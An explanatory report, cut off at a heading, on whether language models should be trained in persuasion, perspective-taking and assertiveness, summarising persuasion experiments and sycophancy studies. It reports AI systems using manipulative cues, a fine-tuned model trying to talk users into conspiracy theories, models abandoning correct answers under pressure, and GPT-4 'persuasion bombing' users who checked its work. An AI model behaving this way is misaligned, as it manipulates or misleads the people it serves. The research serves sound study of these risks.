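# Should language models be deliberately trained in persuasion, perspective-taking and assertiveness?

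## What would it mean to train a model in these social skills?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write by processing an enormous amount of text. Chatbots and AI assistants run on these models, and much of what people ask them for is help in dealing with other people, such as advice on a family quarrel, a letter to a landlord or help negotiating with a supplier. People working on AI safety disagree about whether developers should deliberately train models in the social skills these tasks require, because the skills are dual use, meaning they can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. For example, a model that can persuade a patient to take her medicine can probably also persuade her to buy a useless supplement.

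Assertiveness means stating a position, keeping it while it is justified, and giving it up when there is good reason to. Perspective-taking means working out what another party knows, believes, wants or feels. Researchers who test for it in models often call it theory of mind. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. A developer deliberately trains a model in one of these skills by choosing to reward or demonstrate it, but the skill may also develop as a by-product of training for something else.

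### A refund for a kettle

Suppose a user wants an assistant to get her money back for a kettle that stopped heating after five weeks, and the shop's chat clerk replies that returns close after thirty days. The assistant here is a delegate, an agent that acts for someone in dealings with others, and the user is its principal.

The assistant is being assertive if it replies that the thirty-day limit covers changes of mind and that under its own terms the shop must refund faulty goods for a year, and repeats this when the clerk pastes the same sentence again. If the clerk then points to a line excluding that model of kettle, the assertive course is to check the line and drop the claim if it is there. The clerk cannot see the kettle, has probably dealt with invented faults before, and may need a photograph before she can approve anything. An assistant that takes her perspective works this out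 and sends the photograph before she asks. It has persuaded her if she began the chat meaning to refuse and ends it by issuing the refund.

A model can have any one of these skills without the others. An assistant can repeat a sound claim five times to an unmoved clerk and never try to find out why she is unmoved. It can work out exactly what she needs and then accept the first store voucher she offers. A stock message with a receipt and a photograph might win over most clerks, even if the assistant sending it would have given in at the first objection and has no model of the particular clerk reading it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports in its title a similar separation in real systems.

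Researchers do not all use "assertiveness" in this sense. The scoring instructions in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) define it as how strongly and confidently a statement presents its arguments, so "certainly" scores above "might". This definition covers only wording, and an assistant can decisively demand a refund that the shop does not owe. Similarly, *AssertBench* (2025), which tests how models respond when a user frames a factual statement one way or the other, found that most of the models stood firmer on facts they had misjudged under neutral questioning than on facts they had judged correctly. *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that certainty and persuasion are separate components of assertiveness inside a model. For decisions about training, it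 is clearer to treat persuasion and assertiveness as separate skills, since persuasion requires changing another party's mind and assertiveness does not.

### What the training consists of

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. People wrote some of those documents to persuade others, so the model can pick up rhetoric and argument along with grammar, as Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. Developers then shape the model's behavior through post-training, the stage at which they would normally teach a social skill on purpose.

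In supervised fine-tuning, one form of post-training, the model imitates example conversations that the developer has chosen. For the refund assistant, the developer might gather a few thousand complaint chats that ended in payment and train the model to write the customer's side. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this method for political persuasion. They had already run an experiment in which models tried to change British adults' minds on political issues, and they drew their training examples from the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues. A weakness of this method is that the model also copies parts of a successful conversation that had nothing to do with its success.

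Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the examples with a score. The model tries out responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) builds a courtroom game from records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model in training plays the prosecutor and is the sender, the party trying to persuade. A second model plays a juror and is the receiver. The prosecutor gets a fixed list of evidence and three turns to speak, and after each turn the juror reports a probability of convicting. Most of the prosecutor's score comes from the rise in that probability over the game, with a small bonus for correct formatting. In the plainest version of the game, nobody shows the model how to argue, so it learns from the score alone to do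 whatever makes the juror more likely to convict.

A program can play the juror thousands of times. Human listeners are slower and cost more, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score, such as how far a reply will move a listener's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on 56,283 conversations. At each turn, their chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This method doesn't change the chatbot itself, so the team could apply it to closed commercial models such as GPT-4.5 as well as to open ones.

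Developers could train perspective-taking and assertiveness by the same method, with different scores. They could reward an assistant for inferring correctly what the clerk knows, or for keeping a right answer under pressure and dropping a wrong one. In both cases, they can often check the model's answer against a fact. A persuasion score depends instead on the listener's reaction, and listeners may be persuaded of something false as readily as something true.

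### Scoring success

The usual score is the belief shift, μ_T − μ₀ in the notation of Wei and colleagues. Here μ₀ is the receiver's initial belief in whatever the sender is arguing for, and μ_T is that belief after the last of T rounds. If the clerk starts out giving a 0.30 chance that the shop owes this customer a refund and ends at 0.55, the belief shift is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25.

Comparing such figures across experiments takes some care, because starting points, scales and controls differ. Wei and colleagues used a neutral juror who starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one who starts at 0.1, so the largest possible shift is 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) measures the receiver's agreement on a seven-point scale and reports an average gain of 1.27 for its best model, which would be impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. Hackenburg and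 colleagues asked people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and compared those who had talked to a model with a control group who had not, so that changes of opinion that would have happened anyway are not counted as persuasion.

A new belief also doesn't always lead to a new action. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, some of whom talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro while others read information cards. In the health task, talking to Gemini rather than reading cards made a detectable difference to how people's preference between two food supplements changed, but no detectable difference to whether they gave up bonus money for a trial or asked to consult an adviser.

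The most serious limitation of the belief shift is that it measures only how far the receiver moved. The clerk's shift would be 0.25 whether the assistant sent a photograph of a burnt-out heating element or made up a story about a child with scalded hands. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their formula captures how effective the persuasion was but not how the sender went about it.

### Fair means and unfair

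*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, a distinction that several later papers use to fill this gap. Both consist of outputs likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making.

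The wording depends on an output's likely effect, not on what the speaker intended. That suits language models, because researchers disagree about whether a model can have intentions, a dispute that Jones and Bergen describe but don't resolve. It also covers more than lying. A message that frightens the clerk with a remote but real prospect of a lawsuit may contain no false statement and still work by bypassing her judgement. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, explains in everyday terms that persuasion offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation forgoes that process by deceiving them. He uses "persuasion" only for the fair kind, while El-Sayed and colleagues use it for both.

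They also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in bypassing someone's ability to reason, and outcome harm lies in what the person then believes or does. Either can easily occur without the other. If the assistant invents the scalded child and the clerk pays a refund that the shop owed anyway, nobody has lost money, but the assistant has still wronged the clerk. If it sends a genuine photograph and sound reasons, and her manager later disciplines her for exceeding her authority, the harm is all in the outcome. On this account, manipulation always involves some process harm, though other considerations can outweigh it, and rational persuasion involves none.

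Judging persuasion by its process is practical for training because a developer can see the process in a transcript, while outcomes depend on the user. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI that persuades people to track their calories, which may help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight.

They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because real conversations mix the two. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence on exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. The refund case is harder still, because their definitions concern outputs that reach users, and the clerk is not the assistant's user. She never chose to deal with the assistant, which seems a reason to hold an assistant acting on someone's behalf to at least the same standard.

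### A true but one-sided argument

Suppose the customer told her assistant that she had dropped the kettle a week before it failed. The assistant sends the clerk the photograph, the receipt and the clause on faulty goods, all genuine, but doesn't mention that she dropped the kettle.

Cherry-picking can be hard to classify. It uses relevant facts and says nothing false, so it fits a quick reading of the definition of rational persuasion. But El-Sayed and colleagues also list it among the mechanisms of AI persuasion because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more, and they rate its group, alterations of the choice environment, as an intermediate risk. Jones and Bergen use the selective use of facts as their example of a case where there may be no clear line. They also pass on a useful test from the philosophical literature. Someone persuaded by reasons understands how and why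 her mind changed and stands by the change, while someone who discovers that she was manipulated feels "played".

The clerk would have good reason to feel manipulated, because the cause of the fault decides whether the terms apply. She would have no complaint if the assistant had left out only that the customer had since seen the same kettle cheaper elsewhere. The omission in the kettle case is manipulative because the missing fact could have changed her decision. It probably also matters whether the listener knows she is hearing one side. A shop clerk expects a customer's assistant to argue for the customer, but someone who asks a health chatbot which supplement to take has no reason to expect advocacy.

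Measurements of manipulation can easily miss selective omission. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. Selective omission was not among them, so a model that persuaded entirely by leaving things out could score zero. The information cards in their control group were also one-sided by design.

### Ability, inclination and by-products

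Capability is whether a model can change people's minds when it tries, and propensity is whether it tries, or uses a particular tactic, without being asked. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction, between persuasive success and persuasion attempts, and *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced a test that scores only the attempts. Capability and propensity need separate tests because a clumsy model can lobby every user and change few minds, while a highly persuasive one may stay neutral until someone instructs it otherwise.

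Akbulut and colleagues found that, in conversations about public policy, Gemini 3 Pro used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to use such cues, and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal and told not to deceive. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

Even the 8.8% comes from a model instructed to win someone over. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) removed that instruction and simulated ordinary requests for advice or information to five models. They labelled 7,657 of the models' turns, and all but three contained some persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of human replies to similar questions on Reddit. The count is generous, because the most common technique, logical appeal, would fit a good deal of plain explanation. The researchers also caution that the presence of a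 technique does not show that a message persuades. The differences between the models are more telling. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to use logic and evidence, while Qwen3 tended to use encouragement and positive emotion. The researchers infer that training data and post-training shape these habits, which would make them by-products of ordinary development. That is plausible, although their comparison cannot show which step of training was responsible.

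Deliberate training also has side effects. Chang and colleagues removed 280 deceptive arguments from a collection of persuasive arguments on uncontroversial topics, then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the roughly one thousand that remained. They tested it on simulated users who doubted various claims, without instructing it to persuade them. The rate at which it tried to talk users into conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%. The rate rose from zero to 4% for claims that almost anyone would call harmful, and barely changed for controversial claims. The tuned model also tended to take a side where the original had laid out several views, so the examples of persuasion apparently taught it to take a firmer stance. The study used only one dataset and one small model, but the developers of a refund assistant still could not assume that training it on honest arguments would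 affect only how well it argues when asked.

### Four positions

One position is that models should be trained in all three skills because the work people want them to do requires it. Wei and colleagues begin by claiming that models need training in persuasion for tasks such as running a company or negotiating. An assistant that understands the clerk and holds its ground but cannot convince her will fail to get its user's money.

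Others would train only some of the skills. In *Socially Aware Language Technologies*, Yang, Hovy and colleagues (2025) call for building social awareness (emotional intelligence, cultural competence and perspective-taking) into language technology, and judge that the models of the time did not yet have it. Their programme does not require rewarding a model for changing people's minds. Assertiveness could also be included, because a model can be rewarded for keeping a correct answer whether or not it persuades anyone.

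Wei and colleagues themselves conclude that models should be trained in persuasion under constraints. Formally, they would maximise the belief shift μ_T − μ₀ while keeping an alignment score L, which measures how fairly the sender argued, at or above a floor L₀. In practice, a developer might subtract points for unfair tactics. The scheme depends on how well someone can measure L, and a judge could miss an omission like the assistant's failure to mention the fall.

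The last position is to avoid training for persuasion. Its supporters can point to the conspiracy theories in Chang and colleagues' experiment, and developers' own policies are relevant to how realistic it is. But if the habits that Poungpeth and colleagues counted do arise from ordinary training, leaving persuasion off the list of training targets will not keep it out of a model. A developer would still have to decide whether to accept those habits or train against them.

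## Should a model be trained to hold its ground?

If the clerk tells the refund assistant three times that the shop owes nothing, the assistant may agree even though she has given it no reason to. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy. The need to prevent it is the main argument for training assertiveness. An assistant that concedes too early in a negotiation loses money for the person it represents, and a medical assistant that drops a correct warning because the patient dislikes it can cause greater harm. But models also make mistakes, and users need to be able to correct them, so developers have to make a model firmer without teaching it to ignore corrections.

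### How readily models give way

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), Tan, Chin and colleagues tested nine models for both problems with a procedure called DuET-PD. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects such as law and physics, and SALAD-Bench, which tests whether a model picks the safe answer on topics such as misinformation. After a model answered, it received three messages arguing for a plausible wrong answer if it had been right, or for the right answer if it had been wrong. Every message asserted the answer it argued for, and most also appealed to statistics, logic, experts, institutions or emotion. After each message, the team asked the original question again, but kept this check out of the conversation so it could not affect what followed.

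GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 55.85% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly at first and 27.32% after three misleading messages. Tan and colleagues describe the second figure as the share of cases in which GPT-4o kept its correct stance, but their results show that it is a share of all the questions. GPT-4o abandoned about 51% of the answers it originally had right, the lowest share of any model. The average across the nine models was 79%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, abandoned 97%. The models kept a larger share of their correct answers on the safety questions, where GPT-4o abandoned only 12%.

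Most of the open models abandoned correct answers without being given an argument. When the messages simply repeated the wrong answer, the seven open models gave up 76% of their correct answers, slightly more than when the messages cited evidence. The two OpenAI models gave up 32% in response to repetition alone and 41% in response to apparent evidence. This suggests that the OpenAI models were responding partly to the content of the messages, although that content supported a false answer.

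Newer versions of a model sometimes gave up correct answers more often. On the safety questions, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 94% of its correct answers, compared with 81% for its predecessor, and new releases of two other open models showed similar increases. Tan and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to score replies. If people prefer replies that agree with them, this training rewards agreement. The explanation is plausible, but successive versions of a model differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of this training.

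Larger models are not reliably harder to mislead either. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, put six models through up to four rounds of persuasion on yes-or-no questions. They measured robustness as the share of cases in which persuasion did not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 averaged 49% with 7 billion parameters and 33% with 72 billion. Robustness also varied widely by subject. GPT-4o-mini scored 84% on general knowledge but 43% on medical questions, where a wrong concession could do the most harm.

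Neither study tested the leading models of 2026, so their figures are a poor guide to how often those models give way. The newer models may do so less often. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found larger models, and reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, harder to persuade. The Qwen result is an exception to the finding about size. However, a model that is harder to persuade may also be harder to correct.

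### Why resistance alone is not enough

Suppose twenty clerks challenge the refund assistant. Ten are right, perhaps because the terms exclude that kettle, and ten are wrong. The assistant responds well if it accepts a correct challenge or rejects an incorrect one.

| Assistant | True challenges accepted | False challenges rejected | Good responses out of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always yields | 10 | 0 | 10 |
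| Never yields | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Discriminates | 8 | 9 | 17 |

If a model accepts a share *a* of true challenges and a share *b* of false ones, its score is 10 + 10(*a* − *b*). A model that accepts both kinds at the same rate scores 10, however firm or accommodating it is, and it can score higher only by accepting true challenges more often than false ones.

A developer who tests only false challenges would choose the wrong assistant, because the stubborn one scores ten out of ten and the discriminating one nine. The discriminating assistant drops one sound claim in ten but catches eight mistakes in ten, so it is better in real use unless false challenges outnumber true ones by more than eight to one. A developer might reasonably accept a more stubborn model where a wrong concession is dangerous, for example when a user is arguing for instructions that could hurt someone.

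By this score, GPT-4o gets 13.4 on the knowledge questions in DuET-PD, because it accepted 51% of misleading claims as well as 85% of valid corrections. It gets only 11.4 on the safety questions, where it resisted most misleading claims but also rejected about three-quarters of the valid corrections. Llama-3.1-8B accepted almost every correction on the knowledge questions, whether valid (99%) or misleading (97%).

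The two acceptance rates come from different questions, because a model was corrected only where its first answer was wrong. Its confidence in those answers was probably lower, so part of the gap between the rates may reflect that lower confidence rather than any evaluation of the challenge.

### Training on both kinds of challenge

Tan and colleagues tried to teach Llama-3.1-8B the difference using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a post-training method that takes pairs of replies to the same message and makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. For each misleading message, the better reply was a polite refutation and the worse one was Llama's original reply. A second pair favoured the correct answer when the question was repeated. Each conversation had three misleading messages, so it supplied six training examples.

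One version of the training, called Resist, used only these refutations and some examples that rewarded correct first answers. The other, Holistic, added conversations in which the better reply thanked the user for a valid correction and adopted it. The table gives the results on questions the team held back from training. The twenty-challenge score is calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| Questions and training | Correct before any challenge | Corrections accepted | Misleading claims accepted | Score out of 20 |
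|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knowledge, original model | 37.4% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 10.2 |
| Knowledge, Resist | 36.5% | 14.4% | 6.6% | 10.8 |
| Knowledge, Holistic | 37.5% | 89.4% | 73.5% | 11.6 |
| Safety, original model | 72.0% | 71.7% | 94.2% | 7.7 |
| Safety, Resist | 90.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 10.1 |
| Safety, Holistic | 89.0% | 70.3% | 14.0% | 15.6 |

Resist training turned a model that almost always yielded into one that almost never did, and its score barely rose above ten. With holistic training, Llama's accuracy on safety questions after three misleading messages rose from 4.21% to 76.54%, and it still accepted most corrections. The result for corrections is based on only about fifty questions, because the trained model initially got so few safety questions wrong.

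On the knowledge questions the same training achieved much less, raising accuracy after misleading persuasion from 1.25% to 9.93%. This is probably because safe answers have something in common that the model could learn to recognise, and its accuracy on the safety questions before any challenge rose by 17 points. Correct answers in law or physics share no such feature. Llama's initial accuracy on those subjects hardly changed, and a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for judging a challenge to it. The example replies could not teach it to judge, because GPT-4o-mini was given the correct answer when it wrote them. They show how to refute or concede gracefully, and a model can imitate that more easily than it can learn when to do either.

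The amount of training mattered as well as the mix. With 40% of the Resist data, Llama accepted 50% of corrections and 24% of misleading claims on the knowledge questions, for a score of 12.6, which was higher than any amount of Holistic training produced on those questions. On safety, a fifth of the Holistic data produced a score of 16.2, slightly above the score from the full set. Most of the harm from Resist training came from using too much of it. A developer who measured only resistance would have missed this, because resistance kept improving while the rate at which the model accepted corrections fell sharply.

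### Training on past failures

Huang and colleagues tried adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model on cases where it failed. For each of their six models, they took 500 conversations in which persuasion had overturned a correct answer, trained on 400 and tested on the other 100. The training taught the model to identify the rhetorical tactic and resist it. They also tried the simpler remedy of instructing the models to keep correct answers even against persuasive arguments.

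| Model | Robustness at first | With the instruction | After fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The near-perfect result for GPT-4o-mini is limited evidence for training, since the instruction alone accounts for almost all of the gain. The instruction beat fine-tuning for three of the six models. The team suggests that the uneven results may come from differences in earlier post-training or architecture, or from having only 400 examples. GPT-4o-mini was also fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, while the open models were fine-tuned by adjusting a small number of added parameters.

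The more serious problem is that the robustness score counts only cases where the model began with the right answer. A model that refused every correction would score 100%, so we can't tell from the 98.6% whether this model is discerning or stubborn. Tan and colleagues' Resist results give good reason to suspect it is stubborn.

Instructions have the same weakness. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) describes prompting a model to look for rhetorical devices and unsupported claims, and to decide from facts and its own knowledge. This needs no retraining and works with closed models, but it is of limited help if the model's knowledge is wrong. Tan and colleagues tried a more even-handed instruction, to accept correct information and avoid being swayed by incorrect information. With it, Llama-3.1-8B still abandoned 95% of its correct answers on the knowledge questions, down from 97%.

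A model has to judge arguments to yield at the right moments, and current models appear to do this poorly. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that models could debate coherently and change people's beliefs, but could not show that they understood how good an argument was or whether its premises supported it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of which arguments change minds with what had actually persuaded people. All the models agreed only slightly with the human results, and they gave more weight to signs of credibility and to overlap with the topic. People are an imperfect standard because they fall for bad arguments too, but signs of credibility are easy to fake, so a model that relies on them will often yield when it shouldn't.

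This favours giving models ways to check a challenge as well as training them to respond to one. The refund assistant can read the terms to see whether the clerk is right about the exclusion. Models in the multiple-choice tests had no way to look up the answer.

### When the manner does the persuading

One objection to training assertiveness is that a firm manner may persuade people whether or not it is justified. A developer trying to make a model more reliable could then accidentally make it more persuasive, including when it is wrong.

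Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Never say never*. They had ChatGPT-3.5 play a robot trying to get a reluctant patient to physiotherapy, and gave it different background information and personality instructions. Twenty-seven people in Switzerland then each rated 25 of the robot's messages. The more assertive a message seemed, the more convincing people found it. With the other factors in the model held constant, a message one standard deviation higher in perceived assertiveness was on average 0.735 standard deviations higher in perceived persuasiveness, compared with 0.175 for expressiveness.

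The link is probably weaker than it appears from that number. The assertiveness scale included the statement "The message is motivating", which is close to saying that the message is persuasive. The same people rated both qualities at the same time, so a generally good impression could have raised both ratings. They judged whether the robot would have convinced them if they had been the patient, but none of them had to decide whether to go to physiotherapy.

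*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes a later experiment that did look at decisions. In it, 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment choices with an agent based on GPT-4. Instructions to be assertive, extraverted, conscientious and expressive did not significantly affect how far people followed the agent's recommendations, but information about the user and the decision did. The researchers warn that the study had limited statistical power and that the personality instructions were a weaker intervention, so the agent's manner may still have a real effect. The study does suggest that ratings of how persuasive a message seems are a poor substitute for observing what people do.

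The physiotherapy dialogues also show what can go wrong when a model persists. Practitioners had advised that such a robot should make three attempts before giving up, and should not press a patient when exercise could cause harm. ChatGPT stopped in all 14 dialogues once the patient mentioned flu. But when the patient reported knee pain, it strongly recommended an adjusted session in three dialogues, although it had no information that exercise would help. Two of those three versions had instructions to be assertive. That is too few to show that the instructions were responsible, but developers should test for this kind of mistake. In four other dialogues, ChatGPT offered alternatives after only the second refusal, which the practitioners would have considered too soon.

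A model can also defend an answer too vigorously when someone only asks it to justify that answer. MIT Sloan reports a study in which 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Many of their prompts asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that the model responded to attempts to check its work with appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and with large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Rewarding a model for keeping its answer under questioning could easily encourage persuasion bombing, because an overwhelmed user stops objecting. The training would need to treat a request for reasons differently from a contradiction, and reward replies that make the answer easier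 to check.

People may also be less swayed by a confident manner if they know they are dealing with a machine. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* found that people who knew or suspected an AI was involved were more critical of its arguments. This would give the clerk some protection if the assistant identifies itself, but it would not help a customer who has come to trust a chatbot and stopped checking what it tells her.

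### Matching confidence to accuracy

One reply to the objection is that a model's confidence should match its accuracy. If a model is right about 90% of the time when it sounds 90% sure, listeners can use its firmness to judge how likely it is to be right. Training would then aim to make the model only as firm about each claim as its accuracy warrants, which for some claims means less firm than it is now.

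The same principle explains how far a challenge should move a model. Say the assistant is 90% sure that the shop owes a refund, and that clerks dispute 60% of mistaken claims but only 10% of sound ones. When the clerk objects, the odds that the claim is sound go from 9 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1:

(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6) = 1.5

The assistant should now be 60% sure. It should keep the claim but state it less confidently, and recheck the shop's conditions. If it had started at 70%, the same objection would lower its confidence to 28%, and it should be ready to drop the claim. If the clerk then pastes the same sentence again, the repetition adds almost no new evidence, so the assistant's confidence should hardly change.

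By this reasoning, some of the concessions in DuET-PD were sensible. A model that gets only 37% of the questions right has good reason to take a contradiction seriously, and the messages sounded confident. Llama gave way on nearly everything, including safety questions that it mostly answered correctly, and that is harder to defend.

Models are some way from meeting this standard, and most of those in AssertBench held their position more firmly when they had been wrong. Huang and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 as they answered. The ratings were somewhat informative, since models were more likely to change answers that they had initially rated lower, and their confidence fell over successive rounds before they gave way. But asking for a rating made the models less robust on average in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. The researchers had expected the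 opposite, because people who reflect on their own attitudes tend to hold them more firmly.

They suggest that a model's stated confidence may be only loosely connected to whatever produces its answers, or that giving a confidence rating makes it harder for the model to keep its answer. Either way, teaching a model to say "I'm 90% sure" would not by itself make it behave as if it were 90% sure. They recommend stabilising the answers first and measuring uncertainty separately from the reply. A developer could measure uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times outside the conversation, then train it to be as firm as its accuracy on similar questions justifies.

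Even a well-calibrated model will sometimes be confidently wrong, and it will sound as persuasive then as when it is right. It can reduce the damage by giving its reasons as well as saying how confident it is. An assistant that is 60% sure that a refund is due can quote the clause it relies on and ask the clerk to show it the exclusion. The clerk can then correct the assistant if it has misread the terms.

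## Does persuading someone depend on understanding their point of view?

An assistant that knows what worries someone also knows which argument to use on them. If models persuade people by understanding them, a developer who trains perspective-taking is also training persuasion, even if they never measure it. Perspective-taking would then be riskier to train than it seems, because working out what someone knows and needs seems considerate even when it makes the assistant better at changing their mind.

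Persuasion may be possible without understanding, and understanding may still make it more effective. There is now some evidence for both claims.

### A game that rewards finding out

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues built a game to separate persuading someone from understanding their point of view. A sender must get a receiver to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. In the scenario about AI policy, each proposal affects the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The sender knows all nine of these effects, and the receiver knows five. The sender wants proposal A, but the receiver initially prefers C.

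Suppose the receiver cares about all three things. It will switch to A if it learns that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if the sender adds that B increases both speed and trust, the receiver will choose B. Every game has this structure, with two facts that win it, two that lose it and five that make no difference. A sender that picks a fact at random *n* times, possibly repeating itself, wins with probability

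P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of picking neither losing fact, and the term in brackets is the chance of picking both winning facts given that. The product is highest at six picks, where it is 0.221 × 0.340, or about 7.5%. To do much better, a sender has to know what the receiver knows and wants.

In the first experiment, the receiver was a program that rhetoric could not influence. It accepted whatever the sender told it as true and chose the proposal that best fitted its preferences. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. In some games the sender could see the program's knowledge and preferences, and in the others the sender had to ask about them. The senders were 124 people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

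When o3 could see what the program knew and wanted, it won 65% of its games, compared with 22% for people. When players had to find this out themselves, o3 won 6%, which is no better than chance, and people won 29%. In those games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and disclosed 5.3. Disclosing five facts at random wins about 7% of the time.

The model o3 was good at using information about the receiver's mind but bad at obtaining it. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 associates familiar cues with familiar replies and lacks a working model of how someone's beliefs and desires lead to a choice. They accept that other weaknesses could produce the same result, such as poor planning over several steps or difficulty with a receiver who reveals much less than a person would.

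### The same model against people

The team then replaced the program with people. In the second experiment, the receivers got a set of preferences and earned a bonus for choosing accordingly. In the third, receivers acted on their own preferences, which the team had estimated with a survey.

| Receiver | What the receiver knows and wants | o3 succeeds | Human senders succeed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
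| Program | Hidden from the sender | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Shown to the sender | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned preferences | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own preferences | Shown | 94% | 54% |

o3 did far better against people than against the program when it had to work in the dark, and it hardly tried to find anything out. In the second experiment it asked 0.4 questions per hidden game and still succeeded in about half of them. The program would have yielded in only 2% of those same conversations. So a model can persuade people without the skill that the first experiment tested.

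In the second experiment, the receivers never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the program's choice would have been, and in 19% of games they chose a better one, so the results don't show that o3 talked people into bad choices. Some of the difference between people and the program came from ties. When two proposals were equally good for the receiver, the program kept its original preference, while a person could choose the one the sender wanted without losing anything. People also volunteered what they wanted to know. But their cooperation can't explain the whole difference, because a sender that used this information well would have convinced the program too. In the third experiment, o3 apparently tried to change what people valued, in one game by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

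The table also shows that o3 succeeded more often when it could see the receiver's mind, by 59 percentage points against the program, 15 in the second experiment and 51 in the third. The gains against people are much less certain. The 15-point difference was not statistically significant, and the 94% represents 17 of only 18 games. The team had also excluded more than half of the games in the third experiment, mostly because receivers' first choices didn't match their estimated preferences, and o3's gain was no longer significant when the team relaxed that rule. Still, o3 could evidently use the information. Teaching a model like o3 to ask the right questions might therefore make it considerably more persuasive, at least when the right argument depends on something the receiver hasn't said.

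### Changing beliefs without arguing

An agent can also change what someone believes by arranging what they see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave six models control of a simulated building, such as a hotel or a hospital. The models had to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make Olivia believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it isn't, a model can let her see it there, send her out and then move it. Harder tasks involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, or up to three goals at once.

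GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants, who attempted the same tasks with a click-and-drag interface. This does not necessarily contradict o3's failure, because the characters in these tasks did whatever the model told them, and their beliefs followed from events that the model controlled. GPT-5 had to plan from information it already had, which o3 also did well. Neither team tested the other's model, and newer models may be better at finding things out.

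The team also turned each task into a story and asked the models what the characters believed. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, answering questions and producing beliefs turned out to be quite different abilities:

| Model | Answered all the questions | Produced the beliefs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 | 148 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 356 | 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 355 | 209 |
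| GPT-5 | 338 | 350 |

GPT-5 ranked last of these four on the questions but was easily the best at changing what the characters believed. Most tests of theory of mind in language models use questions of this kind, so these tests are a poor guide to how well a model can use its understanding.

### Predicting a reaction and choosing a reply

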